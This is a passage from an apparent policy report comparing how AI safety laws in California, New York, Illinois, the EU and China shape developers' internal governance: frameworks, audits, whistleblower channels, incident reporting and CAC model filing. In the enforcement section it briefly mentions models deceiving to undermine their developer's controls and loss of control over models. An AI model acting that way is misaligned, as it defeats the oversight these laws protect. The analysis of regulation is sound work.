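The ban on materially false or misleading statements applies beyond the framework, to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk and anything a large developer says about whether it follows its framework. If a chief executive tells a conference that a risk committee reviews every release, but the committee has not met for six months, the company may be liable. The good-faith exception would not necessarily help, because the statement must also have been reasonable, and an executive who believed the claim but never checked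 it would have a weak defence.

### What the clause leaves open

The governance clause does not require any particular role, committee or independence. A company whose head of research also leads all safety work would lose its presumption under the EU Code, but it could keep this arrangement under the state laws as long as it described it accurately. The company could probably even state that the head of research has the final say on whether safeguards are adequate.

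The framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, some of which recommend separate roles. But a developer could arguably satisfy this requirement by explaining that it had considered such a standard and adopted little of it.

A developer may change its framework at any time. The laws require it to publish a change within 30 days, but they don't explicitly require it to do so before acting on the change. A company might therefore abolish its safety committee, release a model the next day and publish the change three weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the company had to comply with the framework that was on its website at the time, and a court might well agree.

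Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. These rules make it hard to justify hiding who approves a release, since a job title is rarely a trade secret.

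### What New York removed

New York came close to a stronger rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it that March, required a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a framework. The protocol had to designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance and state its requirements in enough detail for an outsider to readily tell whether the company had followed them.

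The version that passed in June, the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept the duty to designate senior personnel but dropped the yearly audit, employee protections and the requirement that outsiders be able to check compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. In her approval memo, partly reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she explained that she was signing on the basis of this agreement, which included a plan for a new state office.

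The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then repealed and replaced the RAISE Act's main article. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza and colleagues. The new text replaces the duty to designate senior personnel with California's governance clause.

| Subject | Bill as introduced, March 2025 | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Law as amended, March 2026 |
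|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility inside the company | Protocol designates senior personnel responsible for compliance | Same | Framework describes internal governance practices in detail |
| Outside check | Yearly independent audit | None | None; framework describes the use of outside evaluators |
| Employees who report dangers | Ban on retaliation, which also protects contractors and unpaid advisers | No provision | No provision |
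| Limit on releases | No release that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Same | None |
| Maximum fine | 5% of the cost of computing power for training, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to change conduct | Available | Available | Not mentioned |

Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that some safety advocates thought the amendments had considerably weakened the Act. The fines support this view, since the final maximum is a tenth of the one legislators had passed. The original bill would have allowed a first fine of $50 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power for training.

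Losing the clause on senior personnel probably matters less than losing the audit or the limit on releases. The clause did not require the designated person to have independence, staff or authority, so a company could have designated its head of research. The June version also allowed redactions to protect employees' privacy, so the public might not have learned any names. Even so, the clause would have given the attorney general a specific person to question when something went wrong.

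Besides the three contacts for official inquiries, New York's amended law requires a privately held developer to identify to the state everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. The state will not necessarily learn from these disclosures who is responsible for the company's safety.

### A reporting line to the directors

The most specific organisational duty in California's law is in its section on whistleblowers. A large frontier developer must provide a process through which certain employees can anonymously report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. Each month, it must update the person who made the report on its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

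This creates a way to reach the board that the company's managers can't lawfully block. If an evaluator reports that the head of research cancelled a test required by the framework, the report qualifies because failing to follow the framework violates the Act. The directors will learn about it within three months, together with the company's explanation. The company may share the report with an officer or director accused in it, but doesn't have to.

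Illinois has copied these rules almost exactly. New York has no equivalent, but Spangler reports that its attorney general's office has publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development to the state, though the portal does not inform the developer's directors.

The channel is open only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem while working on an unrelated product may not qualify. Other employees have to rely on general whistleblower law. The directors have no duty to act on what they read, although a director who received a clear warning will find it difficult to claim ignorance later.

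Enforcement of the channel requirement is also weaker than enforcement of the framework. The civil penalty clauses in California and Illinois do not list failure to set up a channel as a violation. In California, employees can sue over violations of the whistleblower section and recover their legal fees if they win. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The Illinois law has no such procedure and creates no private right to sue, so employees there must rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

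### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the act as building on the California and New York laws. It adds a yearly audit, which starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

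The Illinois audit requirement clearly derives from the bill that Gounardes introduced in New York. Both texts require a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior ...". In the New York bill, this part of the assessment checked compliance with a separate clause that required the developer to designate those people. The Illinois General Assembly adopted the assessment but did not require developers to designate anyone.

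#### Independence and competence

A developer may not hire an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by working with technical specialists.

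These rules let the developer choose its own auditor. The Act does not require auditors to be licensed or periodically rotated, or an official to approve the developer's choice. A developer that received a critical report could hire a different auditor the next year. The Act also does not define "financial interest". An accounting firm that earned far more from a developer through consulting than through the audit might not count as having one, even though it would risk losing the consulting income if it wrote a critical report.

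#### Access

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises, restricting note-taking and copying, and demanding confidentiality.

Some precautions make sense, since a detailed account of how a company protects its models would help a thief. But an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to support a detailed assessment. The legislature evidently expected auditors to keep some records, because it exempted their notes and work papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them.

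The Act gives auditors access to materials but does not expressly entitle them to interview staff. This could make it hard to assess whether senior personnel have any real power. If a framework requires the chief risk officer's consent for every release, the auditor can read the signed consents. But to find out whether the officer felt able to refuse, the auditor would need to speak to the officer and the evaluation team, or find cases in which an objection delayed a launch. An auditor could argue that the required auditing standards call for interviews, and would have good reason to mention a developer's refusal in the report.

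#### The report

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act that contains the framework, model report and audit rules;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- the assessment of internal controls;
- the audit's methodology and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the people involved, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
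- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

That section requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether the company kept its promises as well as whether it published them. The anonymous reporting channel is in a different section, so the compliance check does not automatically cover it, although a thorough auditor would probably treat it as one of the internal controls. The auditor signs, rather than an executive, whereas California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a signed compliance statement from the developer.

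The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and a summary of the findings, and must send the redacted copy to the state. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still make the permitted redactions. New York's original bill would have entitled the attorney general to an unredacted copy on request.

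A developer cannot redact a finding merely because it is unflattering. If an auditor found that the chief risk officer had no staff, the developer would have to publish that unless it could show that doing so would, for example, expose a security weakness. The Act sets no deadline for completing the first audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

### Regulators, penalties and dates

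All three states leave lawsuits over frameworks to the attorney general, but they have chosen very different agencies to receive developers' reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit on 1 January 2028 |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
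| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Anonymous channel inside the company | Required | Not required | Required |
| State's first annual report | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

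Developers also send the agencies summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. In California the developer may specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York the office has to agree to it. The summaries give developers a practical reason to put someone in charge of assessing internal use, because they would otherwise struggle to produce one each quarter.

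New York's DIGIT, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, has the widest powers of the three agencies. Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, previously led compliance at an AI security company. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January through a portal that opened on 10 November, according to EconoTimes. The office can fine a company up to $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model in New York without registering.

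DIGIT can make rules that add reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The amended text is narrower than the law firm Alston & Bird's description of the department as responsible for setting safety standards for frontier models. DIGIT could probably require every framework to identify who approves releases and whether that person also runs research. Requiring companies to give those jobs to different people would be harder, because the Act only requires them to describe their governance.

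California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power to make rules. It can make rules recognising equivalent federal requirements for incident reporting, and a separate department will recommend annual updates to the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers. Neither can decide how much a developer must disclose about its governance. The Illinois Act also has no general rulemaking clause.

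#### Enforcement so far

Neither New York nor Illinois could have fined a developer over its framework by December 2026, because their laws had not taken effect. New York is preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division, will lead the new enforcement unit and that hiring is under way.

California's duties have applied for most of a year. The public can see only part of how well developers comply, because incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general will publish anonymised summaries of the incident and employee reports they have reviewed.

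These summaries will omit some serious events because they don't meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might meet neither condition. California's attorney general could still investigate whether the developer had followed the part of its framework on internal use, and could seek a penalty if it had not.

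The penalty clauses in all three states authorise fines but not orders to reorganise. A court could fine a developer for ignoring its safety committee, but the frontier AI laws do not expressly let the attorney general demand a stronger one. The developer could pay the fine and remove the committee from its framework, provided it published a justification.

### Do developers write their own rules?

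Developers write the frameworks they must follow. The June 2025 version of New York's bill would have limited this freedom by requiring safeguards that, if successfully implemented, appropriately reduced the risk of critical harm. It would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could have argued in court that a developer's safeguards were too weak. Under the amended Act, a developer with weak safeguards complies if it describes them in enough detail, follows its description and meets its reporting duties.

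California's legislators partly addressed this in the findings at the start of SB 53. They wanted to correct the uneven quality of voluntary frameworks, draw on the industry's expertise and avoid burdening smaller companies. Making existing promises compulsory does all three without requiring legislators to decide which safeguards are adequate for a technology that changes every few months.

In the same findings, the legislature gave greater transparency as its aim but acknowledged that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's legislators adopted nearly the same sentence, but neither law requires due care. The findings also call for "standardized" reporting, but the laws standardise only the list of subjects, so one developer may describe its governance in a sentence and another in ten pages.

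While the RAISE Act was still a bill, supporters said in a statement on the New York State Senate's website that it was a commonsense safeguard that would ensure nobody had an incentive to cut corners or put profits ahead of safety. That was optimistic even when the bill included a ban on unreasonable risk. The claim is much harder to defend for the amended Act, because a developer can lawfully avoid some safety work by not promising to do it.

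Pritzker argued at the Illinois signing that the alternative to thoughtful guardrails was to let "a handful of actors" evade accountability, the Daily Herald reports. His argument has more substance in Illinois than it would in the other two states because of the audit. Much of the audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, but the auditor also assesses internal controls, regardless of what the developer promised. An auditor could conclude that a company had fully followed its framework but that nobody senior had the power to enforce it. Illinois could not fine the company for that lack of authority alone, but the company would have to publish the auditor's conclusion.

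## What internal security systems does China require of AI providers?

A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public has to set up particular internal systems and document them for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The company also needs a filing number from the CAC, and officials test the chatbot before issuing one. California, by contrast, lets a large developer choose its own internal governance as long as the developer describes it.

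These duties come from several sets of rules.

| Rules | In force | Main duties inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | 1 March 2022 | Management systems, specialised staff, self-assessment and filing |
| Deep synthesis provisions (synthetic media) | 10 January 2023 | Similar systems, plus checks on what users enter and what the service produces |
| Interim measures for generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Security assessment and filing; rules and quality checks for data labelling |
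| Science and technology ethics review measures | 1 December 2023 | Ethics committee for sensitive research |
| AI ethics review measures | Issued 20 March 2026 | Ethics committee for AI work with ethical risks |
| Interim measures for human-like AI services | 15 July 2026 | Further security duties for AI companions and similar services |

### Primary responsibility

Chinese regulators start from the principle of "primary responsibility" (主体责任), under which the company that runs a service is the first to answer for its security and the state supervises how well it does so. Chinese workplace safety law uses the same principle and makes the head of a company the first person responsible for safety. In September 2021, the CAC and eight other agencies applied the principle to algorithms. According to a summary in the annual report of Vipshop, an online retailer, the agencies told companies to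 set up a responsibility system for algorithm security and an ethics review system, and to improve the part of the organisation that manages algorithm security.

Article 7 of the algorithm recommendation provisions made this binding. The provisions cover feeds, search results, rankings, delivery dispatch and generated content. In the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, a provider must "fulfil their primary responsibility for algorithmic security" through management systems and technical measures for:

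- reviewing how its algorithms work;
- ethics review;
- user registration;
- checking information before publication;
- data security and personal information;
- countering telecom and online fraud;
- security assessment and monitoring;
- responding to security incidents.

The provider must also publish its rules for the service and employ specialised staff in proportion to the service's scale. Article 8 requires the provider to check algorithms, models, data and results regularly.

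Like the EU's quality management rules for high-risk AI, Article 7 lists the subjects a company must cover but gives little detail on how to cover them. It also doesn't require different people to build and review an algorithm, so the engineer who designs a video feed could lawfully run its security review. Under the EU Code of Practice, a different executive should monitor the risk.

Officials can punish a company for lacking one of these systems even if no one has been harmed. They start with a warning and an order to fix the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum is about $14,000, a small amount for a company like Alibaba.

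Directors and chief executives, whom Article 7 does not mention, face more legal risk under the Cybersecurity Law, which requires network operators to have internal security rules and to name a person responsible for network security. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million yuan for the managers directly responsible, where a breach of security duties has especially serious consequences. The amendments also added the law's first article on AI, which commits the state to better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision but gives companies no new organisational duty.

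### Synthetic media and generative AI

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using AI to generate or alter text, sound, images and video. The deep synthesis rules repeat most of Article 7's list and add duties that require staff and procedures. As Pan explains in *“算”无遗“策”*, a provider must check users' inputs and the results, keep a database of features for recognising illegal content, verify users' identities and refute false information that people make with its service. Companies whose tools edit faces or voices must also carry out or commission a security assessment, even if they only supply the technology to someone else.

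The interim measures for generative AI contain no list like Article 7's, but Article 17 requires a provider to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 provisions if its service has "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities". Officials have never defined this phrase specifically for AI. A 2018 rule on internet services gives examples such as forums, chat groups, short videos and livestreams. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, advise companies to read the phrase broadly. In their experience, almost any service open to unspecified users may qualify.

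The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, but the lawyers Xie and Zhao warn that this covers more than it appears to. A model sold to a business is probably covered if the business uses it to answer its own customers, and a test version with many users may be covered too. But a company that develops a model and uses it only internally is outside the measures, however capable the model is.

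### Filing an algorithm

A company in China that has trained a chatbot to help pupils with homework, for example, must first file the algorithm through the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

1. The company registers and names its legal representative and the person responsible for algorithm security (算法安全负责人), as Sabio sets out in *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?* BestHub's *Understanding China’s Algorithm Filing Requirements* adds that this person must supply a commitment letter, an identity card and proof of employment.
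2. It uploads a form on how it fulfils its primary responsibility. According to the law firm Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, the form describes a dedicated algorithm security department and policies on self-assessment, monitoring, penalties for violations, emergency response and ethics review. The CAC has to approve this stage before the company can continue.
3. It describes the algorithm and uploads a self-assessment report, which covers the data, the model, how staff can intervene, the risks and the controls. For synthetic content, the report also explains labelling, the handling of rumours and the protection of users' rights.
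4. It proposes a short public description and links the algorithm to the product.
5. The CAC has 30 working days to accept a complete filing or explain what is missing. Xie and Zhao found in 2023 that corrections usually stretched this to two or three months.
6. The company displays its filing number in the product and reports any change to the filed information within 10 working days.

The filing makes Article 7 more concrete, since a company can't easily leave the security department field blank. But it is still mostly a check on documents, and a firm could buy five template policies and name a junior manager who has never stopped a launch. The 2022 provisions don't give the responsible person independence, a budget or access to the board.

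Outsiders can't check either. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *探析生成式 AI 系列（一）*, note that the public register omits the form on primary responsibility, the self-assessment report and the details of data and risk controls. The information it does include can add little to what a reader could guess. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, quote the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network. According to the entry, the algorithm adds up search, discussion and dissemination popularity and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

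The CAC sees more than this, including the name and source of each training data set. Sheehan and Du found no sign that it gets access to the code. They also doubted whether officials could understand everything they received, citing a report of a meeting at which staff of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms. That was in 2022, and the CAC has handled many more filings since.

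### Filing a model

The homework chatbot also needs a second filing, as a generative AI service, for which officials examine the product itself. The process starts with the provincial internet regulator, according to the Guangzhou industry bureau's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The company obtains a form, assesses its own model and submits the results with its data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions.

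It must also hand over two sets of test accounts, one with its additional content filters and one without, so that officials can see both what a pupil would see and what the model itself produces. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company has to change the model or correct the documents, then resubmit. If it passes, the national CAC reviews the documents again and does its own technical assessment before issuing a number.

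A company that only connects its product to another firm's filed model can use an easier process called registration. The local office handles it, and the company does not have to submit a security assessment report.

Legally, "filing" suggests that a company informs the state, while a licence requires the state's permission. Under the 2022 provisions, officials must accept any filing with complete materials. The second filing works much like a licence, however, because a model can fail its tests. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that disputes over the legal nature of algorithm filing have held the system back, and criticises its unclear scope and poor public disclosure. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, an academic article on generative AI, finds that agencies don't fully perform their own filing duties and recommends clearer review standards and random inspections. A company that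 doesn't know what reviewers look for will tend to prepare for the tests and treat its organisation chart as a formality.

### National standards

In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee published the most detailed guidance on the security assessment, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*. Jia's *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* describes it as the first national document to specify the substance of such an assessment, covering training data, the model and security measures. It was not binding, but it gave reviewers measurable criteria. For example, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The second figure discourages a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything.

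The document also contained some governance requirements. The same person should not both label data and check the labels within one task. The provider should name someone responsible for intellectual property in its training data and outputs, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of its service. The labelling rule separates duties more clearly than anything in Article 7, but at a much lower level of the company than the EU Code, which separates duties between executives. A voluntary national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded the document in November 2025.

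An older standard, GB/T 42888-2023, has applied since March 2024 and covers the security of machine learning algorithms from design to retirement. Pan notes that it has a basic and an enhanced level, and recommends that companies use it as a reference for their own review systems.

### Ethics committees

Ethics review starts at the research stage, earlier than the filing rules, which mostly concern services about to reach the public. Under the science and technology ethics review measures of 2023, an organisation working on AI, medicine or the life sciences must establish an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including technical, ethical and legal experts and someone from outside the organisation. The organisation must staff and fund the committee and protect its independence.

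Pan explains that when the committee reviews an algorithm, it checks whether the design is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and whether the plans for risk assessment and emergencies are reasonable. It can approve a project, require changes or reject it. Formally, it has more power than the risk executive in the EU Code, who has no veto. But the company appoints the members, and a committee that meets occasionally to review research proposals may know little about a model that changes every week.

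Some projects also need a second review from experts convened by a local or industry authority. These include projects to develop algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness, and highly autonomous decision systems for settings that pose safety or health risks. Organisations register their committees and these projects on a national platform. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China published a manual for the platform, *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册* (2023).

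The measures of March 2026 apply this system specifically to AI. According to Latham & Watkins, they require an ethics committee and ethics reviews wherever AI activities may pose ethical risks, and expert review for certain high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health. The Guangzhou company would now have good reason to ask a committee to examine whether its chatbot could make pupils dependent on it. The measures are a trial version, according to their title in the machine translation reproduced in the blog post *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026).

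### Human-like AI services

China's rules on AI companions and other AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. Five agencies issued them. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists their aims as healthy development, national security, the public interest and people's legitimate rights. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes the rules to worries about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, especially among children and older people.

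A draft from December 2025 repeated most of Article 7's list and added contingency plans for major risks. Article 16 of the final text imposes a cybersecurity duty, according to Digital Policy Alert. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* reports that AI companions must also undergo a security assessment once they reach thresholds such as one million registered users.

### Filing numbers and enforcement

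The CAC published its first 30 algorithm filings in August 2022. Two years later there were 1,919 for deep synthesis and 448 for other information services, according to Wang and Yang's *企业如何正确认识算法备案?* The separate count for generative AI services is also rising quickly.

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

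The June figures come from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the October figures from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, the CAC accepted 133 services, including one human-like service and three that run on phones. At this pace, reviewers are unlikely to look closely at how each company makes decisions.

Exclusion from the market is a stronger penalty than the fine. In the summer of 2023, Apple removed close to 100 apps with ChatGPT-style features from its Chinese store and told developers that they lacked the required permits. Wang and Yang report that Huawei, Xiaomi and other store operators won't list a generative AI app without an algorithm filing. In July 2024, Chongqing's regulator summoned the operators of several websites that offered generative AI without a security assessment and filing, and ordered them to stop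 immediately.

Regulators also run campaigns. In 2022 they told companies to examine themselves, inspected some on site and set deadlines for corrections. Another campaign, from November 2024 to February 2025, came with a checklist. Cai's *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考* lists the campaign's targets, which included feeds that trap users in narrow interests, manipulated rankings, unfair treatment of gig workers and algorithms that charge loyal customers more. The worst content can also lead to criminal prosecution. Chambers reports that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, was facing prosecution over pornographic material that the service generated.

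These cases concern missing filings, harmful content and unfair treatment of users. None was based on a security department lacking authority or an ethics committee failing to meet. Companies have learned from them that they need a filing number and effective filters, but have learned much less about how to organise themselves.

### Public opinion and severe risks

Much of the design of these rules follows from their purpose of managing influence over the public. Article 6 of the algorithm provisions requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", and the duty to file depends on a service's influence over the public. California's law, by contrast, targets catastrophic risks, including those from models that a developer uses only internally.

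Besides political speech, the Chinese system covers fraud, privacy, children's welfare and delivery drivers' working conditions, which American frontier AI laws leave to other statutes. Some of its controls would also help against severe risks. For example, a company with a working incident response team can react faster when a hacker uses its model, even if it created the team for another reason.

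Official and semi-official documents increasingly discuss more severe dangers. Version 2.0 of the national standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a report by the state research institute CCID, includes loss of control among five ethical risks of AI. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called human oversight a principle that must not be breached and warned that a flawed or hacked algorithm could spread harm through finance, healthcare, transport and energy.

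None of these documents binds a developer. The binding changes of 2026 mostly extend the existing approach to ethics, emotional dependence and human-like services, and no Chinese rule yet requires a developer to have a senior executive responsible for catastrophic risk. The CAC could change this without a new institution. It already receives a self-assessment, the name of a responsible person and an unfiltered test account for each filed model, so it could add questions about cyberattacks or weapons to the same procedure. Sheehan and Du anticipated this kind of growth in 2022, describing the algorithm registry as scaffolding for further demands on companies.

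## Can one internal structure satisfy all these laws?

A single structure can mostly satisfy all these laws. No law in the EU or the three American states forbids a post or body that another requires, so a developer can build one structure that meets the strictest rule on each point. The developer will still need several sets of paperwork.

A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It sells the model in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. It has a board without committees, a chief executive, a head of research and a twelve-person safety team that reports to the head of research. All three states treat it as a large frontier developer. It has signed the EU Code of Practice and is much too big for the simplified rules for small firms. It sells no high-risk systems and has fewer than 45 million monthly users in the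 EU, so the rules on quality management systems and on platforms' compliance functions do not apply.

### What the company should build

In the table, "rewards" means that having the post makes it easier to prove compliance with the law. The Code appears only in that column because it is voluntary. A law listed under "ignores" may still require the company to describe the post accurately.

| Post or body | Required by | Rewarded by | Ignored by |
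|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | None | EU Code | All three states |
| Top executive who owns the risk, such as the head of research | None | EU Code | All three states |
| Risk executive who does not run research | None | EU Code; Illinois, where the auditor will assess senior staff's powers | California, New York |
| Head of internal audit | None | EU Code; Illinois, where the auditor will assess internal controls | California, New York |
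| Outside auditor | Illinois, from 2028 | EU Code, where appropriate | California, New York |
| Anonymous reporting channel that reaches the directors | California; Illinois, from 2027 | EU Code, as a sign of a healthy risk culture | New York |

If the company sold only in the United States, it could leave the head of research in charge of everything, provided it described this arrangement honestly, opened the channel and hired an auditor for Illinois. Because of the EU Code, the board should also form a risk committee, and the company should appoint a chief risk officer and a head of internal audit. The safety staff who test models should report to the chief risk officer. New York also requires three named contacts, who can come from the legal department.

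### Where the laws pull apart

**Independence.** California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the EU cannot fine one merely for breaking the Code. If the company's framework describes the chief risk officer's separation from research, California could fine the company for not maintaining it, even though the separation is a voluntary condition in Europe. A cautious lawyer might therefore leave it out of the American document, although New York's requirement for detail makes that harder to justify.

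The chief risk officer also has to oversee more kinds of risk for Europe. As CSIS notes, the EU covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, in addition to the weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that the states cover.

**Outside audit.** The Code's test of an auditor's independence is stricter than the Illinois ban on financial interests, so the company should use it to choose an auditor. One firm could do both the Illinois audit and the Code's outside assurance. The company will have to publish the Illinois findings, so the board may want a separate, confidential report on whether the company's processes are good enough.

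The company can write one full framework, send it unredacted to the EU's AI Office, and post a redacted version on its website to comply with US state laws. Because those state laws require publication, Europeans will also be able to read how the company handles catastrophic risk. The chapters on manipulation, which only the EU requires, may stay confidential.

**Reporting to authorities.** The states set different deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the 72-hour limit in Illinois falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code's deadlines also depend on severity. One incident team can work to the shortest deadline, but it has to apply a different legal test for each authority. For example, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count as a critical safety incident in California but could still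 interest the AI Office.

### Adding a service in China

A company offering a public chatbot in China would need a person responsible for algorithm security, a department to support that person and, if the work raises ethical risks, an ethics committee. The structure above includes none of these. The chief risk officer could perhaps formally take the algorithm security role, but much of that job concerns illegal content, fraud and filings with the Cyberspace Administration of China, so a manager in a Chinese subsidiary would be a more practical choice.

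The filing process creates a more serious problem, because officials expect a test account without the additional content filters. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive in June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A developer under such a directive could not lawfully give Chinese officials the test account. It could instead build its Chinese service on a local firm's filed model, and the service would then need only the simpler registration.

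### When states accept federal rules

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, all three state laws let a developer satisfy at least some requirements by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. California's clause covers only incident reporting, so state law would still require a developer using it to have a framework.

Illinois, unlike California and New York, accepts a federal standard only if it also requires outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. If Congress required incident reports but no audits, the company might be able to satisfy California and New York by sending one report to the federal government, but Illinois could not accept that report as a substitute.

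Congress can preempt state law without the states' consent. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all.

### The executive orders

The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then called for a single federal standard in place of "50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

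His order of 11 December 2025 instead directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law, eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted its own frontier law in July.

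A lawsuit against one of these laws would need a legal basis other than the order. Without a federal frontier AI statute for the state law to conflict with, the government would probably have to argue that the law unduly burdens interstate commerce. The White House made a related argument to Congress in March 2026, when it called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). Its proposal would have let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children.

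The June 2026 order does not displace any state law either. It set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the federal government access to models before release.

### The June draft and its successor

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from enforcing, for three years, any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still have regulated what happens after a model is deployed. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this ban could cover all three frontier laws. Roll Call (2026) reports that Trahan's office preferred to describe those laws as "federalized", because the draft would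 have imposed similar duties nationwide.

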